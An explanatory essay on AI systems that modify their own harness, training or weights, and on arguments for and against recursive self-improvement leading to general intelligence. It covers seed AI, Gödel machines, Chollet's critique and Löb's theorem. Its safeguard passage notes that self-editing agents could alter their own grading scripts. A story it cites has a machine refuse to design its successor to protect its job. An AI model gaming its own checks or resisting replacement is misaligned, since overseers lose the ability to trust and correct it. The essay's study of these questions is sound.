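# AI systems that redesign themselves, and whether this is a route to general intelligence

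## What it means for an AI system to change its own structure

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own design or learned parameters, so that the changed system runs later tasks. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the wish for software that improves itself to the beginnings of computer science. Such software stayed largely theoretical until language models could write working programs. Much of a modern AI system is ordinary software, so a model that can program can also edit the software it runs in.

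Some researchers think that a system that repeatedly redesigns itself could reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. This claim is usually hard to assess because writers use "self-improving" both for a program that saves a note for later and for one that would rebuild its own neural network.

### A model and the software around it

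A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later stages of training reward useful answers. The weights sit within an architecture, which consists of the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. Two models can share an architecture and still behave quite differently because training gave them different weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so experiments that retrain a large model are much harder to afford than experiments that edit software.

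A model on its own cannot open a file or keep a record from one call to the next. The harness (older papers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that provides these abilities. It determines what input the model receives, which tools the model can call, what information is kept between calls, and when the model stops. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes a coding agent as the model plus everything engineers build around it.

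Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop refunds the wrong amount of tax. The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any saved notes on the project and the user's request into one text, which it sends to the model. The model outputs a request to search the code for "refund". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends it back. The model then outputs requests to read one of the files, replace a line in it and run the shop's tests, and the harness carries out each one in turn. Two tests fail. The harness adds the error messages to the text, the model outputs another edit, and the tests pass. When the model's output signals that the job is done, the harness may run a final check of its own before it ends the loop. The model's weights don't change during this process.

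Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have settled on much the same loop, according to Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*. But the details of a harness matter a lot. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide it into four editable parts: how it manages context and memory, how it controls the loop, the interface that turns model output into commands, and the checks that run before the agent stops. They cite evaluations in which the same model failed in different ways in different harnesses. It might quit before testing its work in one and repeat a failed command in another. The amount of text the model had to process per solved task could differ tenfold.

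### The layers that a system might change

A system's structure is everything, apart from its weights, that determines how it works: the harness, the training procedure and the network architecture. The table lists the layers from easiest to hardest to change.

| Layer | What it contains | Who changes it today |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | Standing instructions; notes and records from earlier tasks | Developers and users write the instructions; many agents add to their own notes |
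| Tools | Programs that the model can call, such as file search or a web browser | Developers supply most of them; some agents write their own |
| Control code | Turn limits, trimming of old text, delegation, checks before stopping | Mostly developers; in experiments, a second model or the agent itself |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Code and instructions for diagnosing failures and drafting edits | Researchers; a few experimental agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, edit their own |
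| Training code | Programs that prepare data, set the objective and run the training | Company engineers, with growing help from AI |
| Network architecture | Layers, connections and operations | Researchers, sometimes with automated search |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Training algorithms under company control; in experiments, sometimes with data that the model itself generated |

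Changes to the harness are fast and easy to undo. Changes to the weights take longer and cost more, but they affect the model's behaviour across all its tasks, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. This is partly why Weng expects self-improvement to begin with the harness and not with a model that rewrites its weights directly. However, *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates a model's weights and harness together.

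The procedure that proposes changes is particularly important because improving part of it, such as how it diagnoses failures, could help with every later edit, including edits to the diagnosis itself. A better search tool, by comparison, helps only with tasks that involve searching.

### Three tests for self-modification

A change counts as self-modification if the system itself proposed it, it lasts beyond the task in which it arose, and it alters how the system runs later tasks. A person or an automatic test may still accept or reject the proposal. The change does not have to be an improvement, since an agent can easily make itself worse.

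Ren and colleagues give a formal version of much of this. They write an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness. The harness in turn has four components: instructions p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. A separate symbol, Xₜ, covers the temporary state of the current task, such as the conversation so far and any half-finished plan. An update rule U then produces the next agent from the earlier ones and from Eₜ, the material that the agent generated by running:

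Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

Eₜ might be a record of successes and failures, a critique or a finished edit. If only the harness changes, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ but Σₜ₊₁ ≠ Σₜ. A change in Xₜ alone does not count, so learning within one conversation is excluded. A model that picks up a user's preferred style halfway through a chat loses that adaptation when the chat ends, unless something writes it into memory.

Ordinary training makes lasting changes that alter later behaviour, but it doesn't count as a system changing itself, because people propose the changes by choosing the data, the objective and the algorithm. Ren and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes "indirect" cases, in which an agent's own activity yields training data and an outside algorithm uses the data to produce new weights. It seems reasonable to include such a case when the agent writes or selects the data in order to change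 itself, but not when a company simply collects the agent's transcripts and trains on them, because the company then initiates the change.

Self-modification is most easily confused with optimisation by an outside model. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish a loop in which a model patches its own harness from one in which an external coding model patches it, and most of the systems they compare are of the second kind. Automated search for network architectures is also external, since one program proposes layouts for a separate network. These methods show that machines can do design work, but not that a system can change itself.

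Under this definition, an agent that saves a note has modified itself, however slightly, only if the harness loads that note into later tasks. Notes can matter, though counting them may seem to set a very low bar. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task only once and have to carry reusable experience forward with their weights unchanged. Saying that a system has modified itself therefore conveys little without saying which layer changed.

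Similarly, an agent that writes itself a new tool makes a lasting change only when it adds the tool to its permanent toolset. Deleting a script after the task leaves the agent as it was, and using a stored tool is not a further change. Ren and colleagues distinguish stored routines that act on the outside world, such as one for gathering wood in a game, from those that act on the agent's own configuration. A routine for rewriting instructions or repairing other tools is of the second kind, and an agent that improves such a routine has improved part of its own means of improvement.

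When a strong model tunes a weaker model's harness, the weaker agent changes but does not modify itself, because it contributes only its logs. One could count the two models as a single system that modifies itself, but the strong model would still draft its next edit in the same way as its last one. By contrast, in Self-Harness, an experiment that Weng describes, the model proposes edits while running inside the harness being revised, so an accepted edit also changes the agent that proposes the edits.

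The hardest case is a model that writes training code for its successor. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, recounts OpenAI's February 2026 statement that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had played an important part in creating itself. Early versions had helped monitor and debug the training. But an early version and the finished model have different weights, so whether "itself" is the right word depends on how the system is defined.

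### What the "self" refers to

The term "recursive self-improvement" is currently used loosely, both for systems that change themselves and for systems that help to create their successors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines the label on his blog as covering AI systems that help to train their successors. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, likewise describes an AI system that designs a better one, which then does the same. Weng allows for both a model that rewrites its own weights and a model that improves the training and deployment that lead to a better successor.

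The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" version from a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other AI systems. In the hard version, a system changes more than the values of its weights and becomes more efficient while keeping the same memories and goals. The post's admittedly unrealistic example is a language model that swaps one type of component in its own network for another and still works afterwards. The hard version preserves the system's goals by definition, whereas a newly trained successor may have quite different goals, even if its predecessor wrote all the training code.

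Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that where one draws the boundary of a system affects what one can say about its abilities. Every loop of improvement depends on a signal that stands in for human judgement, such as a test with a right answer, and something has to produce that signal and change it. If engineers at a company choose the tests and replace them when they stop being informative, then the company improves, with its staff, computers and models, rather than a model alone.

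This objection is fair to raise against much of the talk about AI that builds itself, but self-modification is still a meaningful idea. An agent can change its own harness while people control the tests. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that developers keep the grading scripts where the agent cannot alter them, and Weng wants permissions and security controls outside the loop as well. Careful designs therefore deliberately exclude part of the system from the "self" that the agent can change. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex redesigned itself depends on what counts as the "self". Successive versions contributed to the development of their own line, though no single set of weights redesigned itself. The company also used its product to make a better product, which is normal in the software industry.

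### Which general intelligence?

The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also contested. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, and in October 2025 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a total of 57%, with zero for the long-term storage of new memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also uses ten categories, including learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

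The two lists look alike, but they differ on whether the harness should count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, built-in tools included, because nobody deploys the bare model. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and attached search tools as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. So an agent that writes itself an excellent note-taking system might make real progress on the DeepMind measure, but for Hendrycks and colleagues it might only have disguised its lack of memory. They suggest that a proper long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the weights, in which case changes to the harness alone may never be enough.

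Defining general intelligence by the work a system can do avoids this dispute, because the definition applies whether the competence is in the weights or in the harness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a definition common in expert surveys, under which a system qualifies once it can do the work of most occupations at least as well as a typical worker.

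The threshold for general intelligence also matters. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Self-redesign could be unnecessary for minimal AGI but still matter for full AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general and argue for abandoning the goal of AGI in favour of specialised systems that adapt.

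Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that can do all of AI research and development without human input. Either could arrive first, because a system might do excellent AI research but lack abilities that any educated adult has, or it might have all of those abilities and be no better at designing AI than most educated adults.

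## The argument that self-redesign could lead to general intelligence

The case for self-redesign as a route to general intelligence rests on five premises:

1. Fixed, human-designed structure limits how general present AI systems are.
2. Structure can take the form of code, so the designs within reach include generally intelligent ones.
3. Search can find better designs at a feasible cost.
4. The gains carry over to tasks that the search did not use.
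5. Gains help to produce further gains, or at least do not run out before the system reaches generality.

If all five premises hold, a system that keeps redesigning itself could become generally intelligent. Premise 5 has a strong version and a weak one, and the argument needs only the weak one, because a system whose progress never sped up could still reach general intelligence slowly, provided it didn't stall too early. The premises come from several authors over about sixty years, and the earliest of them were arguing for something else.

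### From the ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. In response to a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job, Good wrote that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

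The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the idea, lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among its later defenders. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already exceeds people at everything, so his argument supports premise 5 only for machines above the human level. It doesn't explain how a weaker machine would reach that level.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He denied that designers could avoid the hard problem of creating intelligence by starting from an unintelligent core. He argued that a system needs some intelligence before it can usefully improve itself, and that a weak system can understand only small parts of itself, so humans would first have to build a crude but complete mind. Early on, it would work on minor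 components, using clear performance measures that programmers supplied.

That describes rather well many of today's harness experiments, in which an agent edits a search tool or a rule for retrying failed commands and a test suite written by researchers scores the result. There is also some evidence for the threshold. Weng describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 program that used a language model to improve code, including the program's own. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

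### Algorithms that generate intelligence

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would not need to be intelligent itself to produce general intelligence. Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to work out how to combine them into one very complicated machine.

One of Clune's reasons is that learning has already replaced hand design in computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let an algorithm learn how to use them. From around 2012 they let the algorithm learn the entire system, which worked better. Clune expects learning to take over the design of machine learning itself in the same way. His other reason is that evolution, a process with no intelligence, produced the human mind.

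The proposal has three pillars:

- **Architectures.** An outer search tries out network layouts and keeps those that learn well.
- **Learning algorithms.** An outer loop trains a network on many tasks until the network becomes quick at picking up new ones.
- **Learning environments.** A program invents the tasks on which the other two depend, along with a sensible order for them.

Clune regards the third pillar as the hardest and least studied. An early attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), generated obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It made a slightly altered copy of an existing course and discarded the copy if it was too hard for every current robot controller or too easy for any of them. If the new course was kept, the controller that did best on it then trained on it. Controllers often stopped improving on a course, and a replacement that had trained on a different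 course went on to do much better.

The third pillar also matters for premise 4. Clune points out that no amount of self-play at Go will produce a system that can drive a car or write poetry, because playing Go never requires those skills. An agent that redesigns itself against a fixed set of coding tasks faces a similar restriction. Most of what Clune describes, though, is external optimisation, not self-modification. He thought the path he describes was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general intelligence first, but was highly uncertain.

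### The argument after language models

Language models can propose changes to a system because they can already read and write code, which nothing in these earlier proposals could do. Weng's near-term path relies on this ability and starts with the harness. In this path, engineers first optimise the harness itself, replacing hand-written rules with more general mechanisms. Mature harnesses then let agents do the research that improves models, and smarter models keep the harnesses from becoming overcomplicated. In Weng's account, the target of optimisation has already moved from instructions to context, then to workflows, harness code and finally the code that does the optimising. The harness is therefore a means of changing the model's weights, and Weng does not predict that harness changes alone will produce general intelligence.

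Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026) comes closest to defending the full argument. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) At a conference that summer, Goertzel met many people who were telling their agents to download a lot of research papers and combine them into a general intelligence. Goertzel expects this to fail because every component needs adjustment to fit the others, and nobody can tune dozens of them at once. Goertzel's alternative is to add one mechanism at a time. Agents built on OmegaClaw, which joins language models to a structured store of knowledge, choose a mechanism from the literature, write the code and compare the new version with its parent under matched conditions. They tune the mechanism until it is worth keeping or they give up on it. People answer questions when the agents get stuck.

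One difficulty is that intelligence may emerge only from many mechanisms working together, so that twenty produce a leap that any nineteen would not. Goertzel replies that a worthwhile mechanism should still help on some tests when it is added. Slow deliberation, for instance, should improve results on hard problems even if it makes a system worse at easy ones. This seems plausible for deliberation, but it is an assumption for the other mechanisms, and a loop that rejects whatever shows no early benefit would discard any mechanism that works only with others. Goertzel presents the claim that each round of redesign makes the next one easier as a hypothesis that nobody has yet demonstrated.

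Good and Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to come first and rapid self-improvement to follow. Clune and Goertzel expect automated design to produce general intelligence, which is a much stronger claim.

### Does human-designed structure hold present systems back?

Models have become much more general while their harnesses have stayed fairly plain, which counts against premise 1. The robotics researcher Eric Jang observes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are starting to do robotic tasks quite competently, though millions of people use these models for other purposes and nobody built them specifically to control robots. If better models can keep taking on new kinds of work in a standard harness, the harness can't be much of an obstacle.

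Improvements to the harness also tend to become part of the model. Weng gives the example of prompt engineering, which means wording instructions so that a model performs well. Many of its tricks mattered less once developers trained models to follow instructions and reason better. Weng thinks that many harness improvements may likewise be temporary fixes for weaknesses that the next model lacks.

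Clune's account of the manual path has not held up very well either. He listed dozens of candidate building blocks and imagined that combining them would take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. He allowed that a few blocks might be enough, and the rise of language models looks closer to that case. He also cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use huge amounts of computation usually win in the long run. Clune takes this as a reason to automate the design of AI, but it is at least as good a reason to train a larger model.

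There are decent replies to these objections. A system's structure includes its training procedure, which people changed to teach models to follow instructions. Part of the recent gain in generality therefore came from redesign, although by people. Some of the remaining gaps also look structural, such as the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. Enlarging a network whose weights stay fixed after training would not fill that gap. Weng argues that managing memory should become a core part of intelligence instead of being left to the surrounding software.

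The argument could even be stronger if models absorb improvements first made in the harness. An agent might find a better way of working by editing its harness, and developers might train the next model on the resulting transcripts. The next round of edits would then start from a more capable model. Either way, Weng expects the interface to outside tools and context to remain, along with the need to specify goals and evaluate results.

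Premise 1 is therefore believable if it means that some limits on present systems lie in their structure, but much less so if it means that human design holds them back, because people keep changing that structure. If engineers would remove the same limits at about the same speed, self-redesign could still lead to general intelligence, but there would be less reason to expect general intelligence to come about that way.

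### Does the space of possible programs contain general intelligence?

Premise 2 looks almost trivially true at first. If a computer can be generally intelligent, some program makes it so, and a system that can write any program can in principle write that one. Clune relies on a similar idea for the third pillar, arguing that a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its results back into itself) could generate any possible learning environment because it can in theory carry out any computation.

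However, a system that can express a design can't necessarily find it. Yudkowsky compares this to knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing which atoms to use or where to put them. Clune warns that if a generator can produce every environment, there may be too many to search, and considers limiting it to worlds that obey ordinary physics.

The search also needs some way to tell whether it is making progress. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the breeder could not use the scores to choose between them until something as clever as a child had already appeared. In other cases the score is misleading. Microwave ovens came out of radar technology, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food slightly faster each year would probably never have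 produced them.

Designs whose parts depend on one another raise a further problem. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five components, each present in 20% of a population independently of the others. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye, so selection without foresight would have very few complete eyes to favour. Evolution avoids this problem by adding parts one at a time, each of which has to be useful when it is added.

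Defenders of the premise can answer that evolution did reach general intelligence despite these obstacles. But it used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success shows that such a search can work but is little evidence that anyone has enough computation to repeat it. A better answer is that a language model doesn't search blindly. Yudkowsky noted long ago that a designer with foresight can make several coordinated changes at once, including ones that would be harmful on their own. A model that proposes edits can also draw on what people have written about software and AI. Weng concludes that once a harness is code, a strong coding agent can explore the same space of designs as a human engineer. But the literature contains no working design for general intelligence, so at some point the model would have to go beyond what it has read.

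Most of these objections concern the resources the search needs, which is premise 3. They affect premise 2 only when the agent can edit just a small part of itself. An agent that can rewrite its training code and network architecture can reach an enormous range of designs. If it can edit only the harness around a fixed model, every design it can reach uses that same model, unless it builds a second model from within the harness. *SIA* (Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) observes that harness edits in such experiments mostly improve software hygiene, such as reading the model's output correctly and retrying failed steps, and rarely add reasoning specific to a subject. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe when the agent can edit its whole structure, but doubtful when it can edit only the harness.

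### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, attacked the whole idea in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Its opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints, cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers rated such an explosion likely or highly likely. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

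Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that every intelligence is specialised, with human intelligence specialised for being human just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. This would undermine premise 4, since there would be no general ability for the gains to carry over to.

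Yudkowsky objects that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including problems with no pattern whatsoever, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Suppose someone has to predict flips of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73% suits one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession uses the flips so far and, after M heads and N tails, puts the chance of heads at

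(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This rule starts at one half, rises to five sixths after four heads in a row, and eventually settles close to the true frequency for a coin with any fixed bias. But it ignores order, so if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. Each of these predictors works in more kinds of environment than the one before it, which gives "more general" a clear meaning.

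The reply seems sufficient to answer the theorem. Premise 4 requires competence across the problems that people meet, so problems without structure don't matter. Chollet also supported the claim by observing that the AI systems of 2017 were extremely narrow, but this isn't true of current models that write software and are beginning to control robots.

Chollet next argues that a mind is only one part of a larger system. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Improving a brain in isolation would then be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. MIRI replies that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences among people reveal little about what other designs could do. Studying the cleverest chimpanzees, for example,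 would not have led anyone to predict rockets. MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started without any human games and, after playing against itself for three days, surpassed everything that people had learned about Go.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that learning can surpass what a human culture has learned within one domain, but it is not evidence of a system redesigning itself, because people designed the program's structure. Go also has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, so the program could easily play and score any number of practice games, whereas there is no comparable score for the quality of a mind.

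Finally, Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. He cites science, which has advanced at a roughly constant rate despite exponential growth in the number of researchers. Yudkowsky accepts this about recent science but blames human institutions, and counters that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster and had only computers to experiment with, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up perhaps fiftyfold. Both rely mostly on analogy here.

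Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had earlier tried to make the point with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, all capable of the same total effort, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can. On average the first contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the next, but the next is worth less by a constant factor f, where f is greater than 1. The AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its speed levels off, but its discoveries keep losing value, so after N discoveries its rate of progress is proportional to 1/fᴺ, which tends to zero.

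The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that contributions shrink by a constant factor, but the simulated contributions fall by 61% and then by 21%. Chollet also chose the random distributions for lack of data, and he admits that progress could be exponential at first if the supply of big discoveries were large. A limited supply means that self-improvement must end eventually, but it doesn't establish whether that would happen below or above general intelligence, which is what the weak version of premise 5 depends on.

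Chollet's position is compatible with much of the argument. In his 2017 essay, he accepts that civilisation may eventually create AI more intelligent than any single person, but he rejects the idea that one such AI could then advance rapidly by itself. His objection is therefore mainly to the strong version of premise 5.

### What human culture shows

People are the only known general intelligence that has greatly extended its own abilities, and they did so without redesigning their brains. Chollet gives the example of a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People today have much the same brain, but they also have writing, mathematics, science and computers. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in a civilisation that has long been improving itself. No individual could build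 a superhuman AI alone, and Chollet expects that no individual AI could build a better one alone either.

This is encouraging in some respects for a system that edits its own harness. Tools and institutions resemble a harness because they surround the human brain, whose design stays the same, and they multiplied what it could do. They also helped with tasks that nobody had in mind when they were created, and some tools helped people make better tools. Culture is therefore a real example of something like premises 4 and 5.

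But the brain was already general when the process began. Chimpanzees live in the same world and have not built a civilisation, which suggests that culture multiplies an ability that must already be there. The comparison is weak evidence that a better harness can turn a narrow model into a general one. Brains and models also differ in an important way, because a brain keeps learning throughout life, so people change with their tools, while the weights of a model in an ordinary harness stay fixed.

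The sceptic can add that culture needed vast numbers of people and thousands of years. But the forum post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists advantages that digital minds have over brains, such as speed and the ability to make copies. Yudkowsky also notes that every newborn human has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy what it knows. The MIRI reply also mentions the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, as evidence that human groups combine their brainpower badly. However, Kasparov had learned from centuries of recorded chess, so his win is weak evidence of what an individual can do without culture.

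Agents may come to resemble a culture more than a lone seed AI. Goertzel plans to have many groups of agents, each run by different people, that continually share what they learn. The comparison with people becomes much less useful once a system can alter its own network or weights, because nobody has ever rewritten a brain in that way and human history has no example of the results.

### Evidence that would bear on the remaining premises

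Premise 3 depends partly on whether self-redesign is a good use of computation. A self-redesigned agent should beat both a good human design and the old agent given the same extra computation to make more attempts. Weng notes that evolutionary search works well where a program can score candidates automatically, as with computer code or matrix multiplication, and struggles where evaluation is slow or ambiguous. Success at choosing worthwhile research questions would therefore be stronger evidence than another gain on a coding test. Self-redesign also requires a way to identify better designs. The Gödel machine, a theoretical self-rewriting program, uses mathematical proof, while practical systems use tests.

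To test premise 4, researchers would freeze the redesigned system and give it new tasks, preferably in subjects and formats that the search did not use. Goertzel would want to see its weakest abilities improve as well as its strong ones, and would disregard a win on one narrow benchmark or a gain that disappears when the same problem appears in a different form. Researchers would also need to distinguish expansion, where the system solves tasks it couldn't solve before, from elicitation, where it succeeds more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.

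Evidence for premise 5 is the easiest to misread, because a score can rise over many generations without compounding if a proposer that never improves simply keeps trying. The label "recursive self-improvement" isn't evidence of compounding either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. A direct test would have the original agent and its improved descendant each try to improve a third agent, using the same model and budget. If the descendant does better, the earlier gains have helped to produce new ones. Repeating the test over several generations would show whether that advantage grows or fades. Without that measurement, growth models can't usefully predict the speed of improvement.

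## How a system can tell that a change is an improvement

A system that edits itself needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. It can require a mathematical proof that an edit will help, try the edit on a set of tasks and compare scores, or keep a population of versions and build new versions from the promising ones. Premise 3 depends heavily on this rule.

### Proof: the Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the strictest rule. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

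The machine runs for a lifetime of T steps, and its initial software has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The designers also supply a utility function u, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step t until the end:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

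Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is an average over possible futures. Time spent on proof search counts as a loss.

The proof searcher starts from axioms about the machine and its surroundings. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the initial program is, what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate u. They also include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code. The machine then works as follows:

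1. The searcher runs small programs that build proofs. These programs can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't enter a proof.
2. Alongside each proof, the small program can write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a "switchprog".
3. A checking instruction tests whether the latest theorem is a "target theorem". A target theorem has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).
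4. If it is, and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine runs the switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, and it may be easy to prove that this will save more time than the rewrite takes.

The optimality theorem shows that if u can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, carrying out any rewrite the machine chooses has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows from the inequality in the target theorem. Its right-hand side is the utility of not switching, which includes the value of every rewrite the machine would find by continuing to search. A rewrite that brings a small gain now but blocks a much larger one later therefore fails the test.

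This guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It covers only rewrites that the machine proves useful, and there may be none. It also requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent. If the designers are wrong about the environment, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful when it actually does harm.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the search for proofs can take so much computation. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-building programs, giving longer programs less. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions receives about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber's searcher is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be this large. The machine could later speed up its own searcher, but only after finding a proof that the speed-up helps.

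The axioms are an even bigger problem. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining a suitable model and proof for changes to complex learning systems. For example, to add a memory tool to its harness, an agent would have to prove how a network with billions of weights will respond to the retrieved notes, on tasks that users have not yet written. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would imply this.

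*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with unlimited computing power, any automatic gate that always reaches a verdict on a proposed change must accept some bad changes or reject some good ones. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires proof never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a classical theorem and that it describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a useful gate.

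Proofs of narrower properties are already practical. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming-language interpreter that accepts a change to itself only if the proof checker Lean verifies an accompanying proof. Language models can propose both the change and the proof. In one example, the system accepts a new rule under which applying a number to other numbers multiplies them all, but rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The proofs establish that existing programs still behave as before, but not that the new feature is worth having.

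### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem covers the first rewrite and all the later rewrites that follow from it. But to find such a proof, the machine may have to reason about a successor that will act on proofs of its own.

Suppose agent A is considering whether to build agent B, which would have the same goals, reason in the same formal system and act only after proving that an action is good. A cannot predict exactly what B will do, since B would hardly be an improvement if it could. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning, which they call "Vingean reflection". A would try to establish that any action B proves to be good is in fact good. Because A and B share a formal system, A would in effect be proving that its own system is reliable.

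Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A can therefore show that a particular conclusion of B's is reliable only if A's system can prove that conclusion directly, so A cannot show that B is reliable in general. The designers cannot fix this by adding an axiom that the whole system, including the new axiom, is reliable. By the same theorem, the system could then prove every statement, including that a disastrous rewrite is good.

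*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A can avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than B, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation has to be logically weaker than the last. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the limits of real machines don't remove the obstacle.

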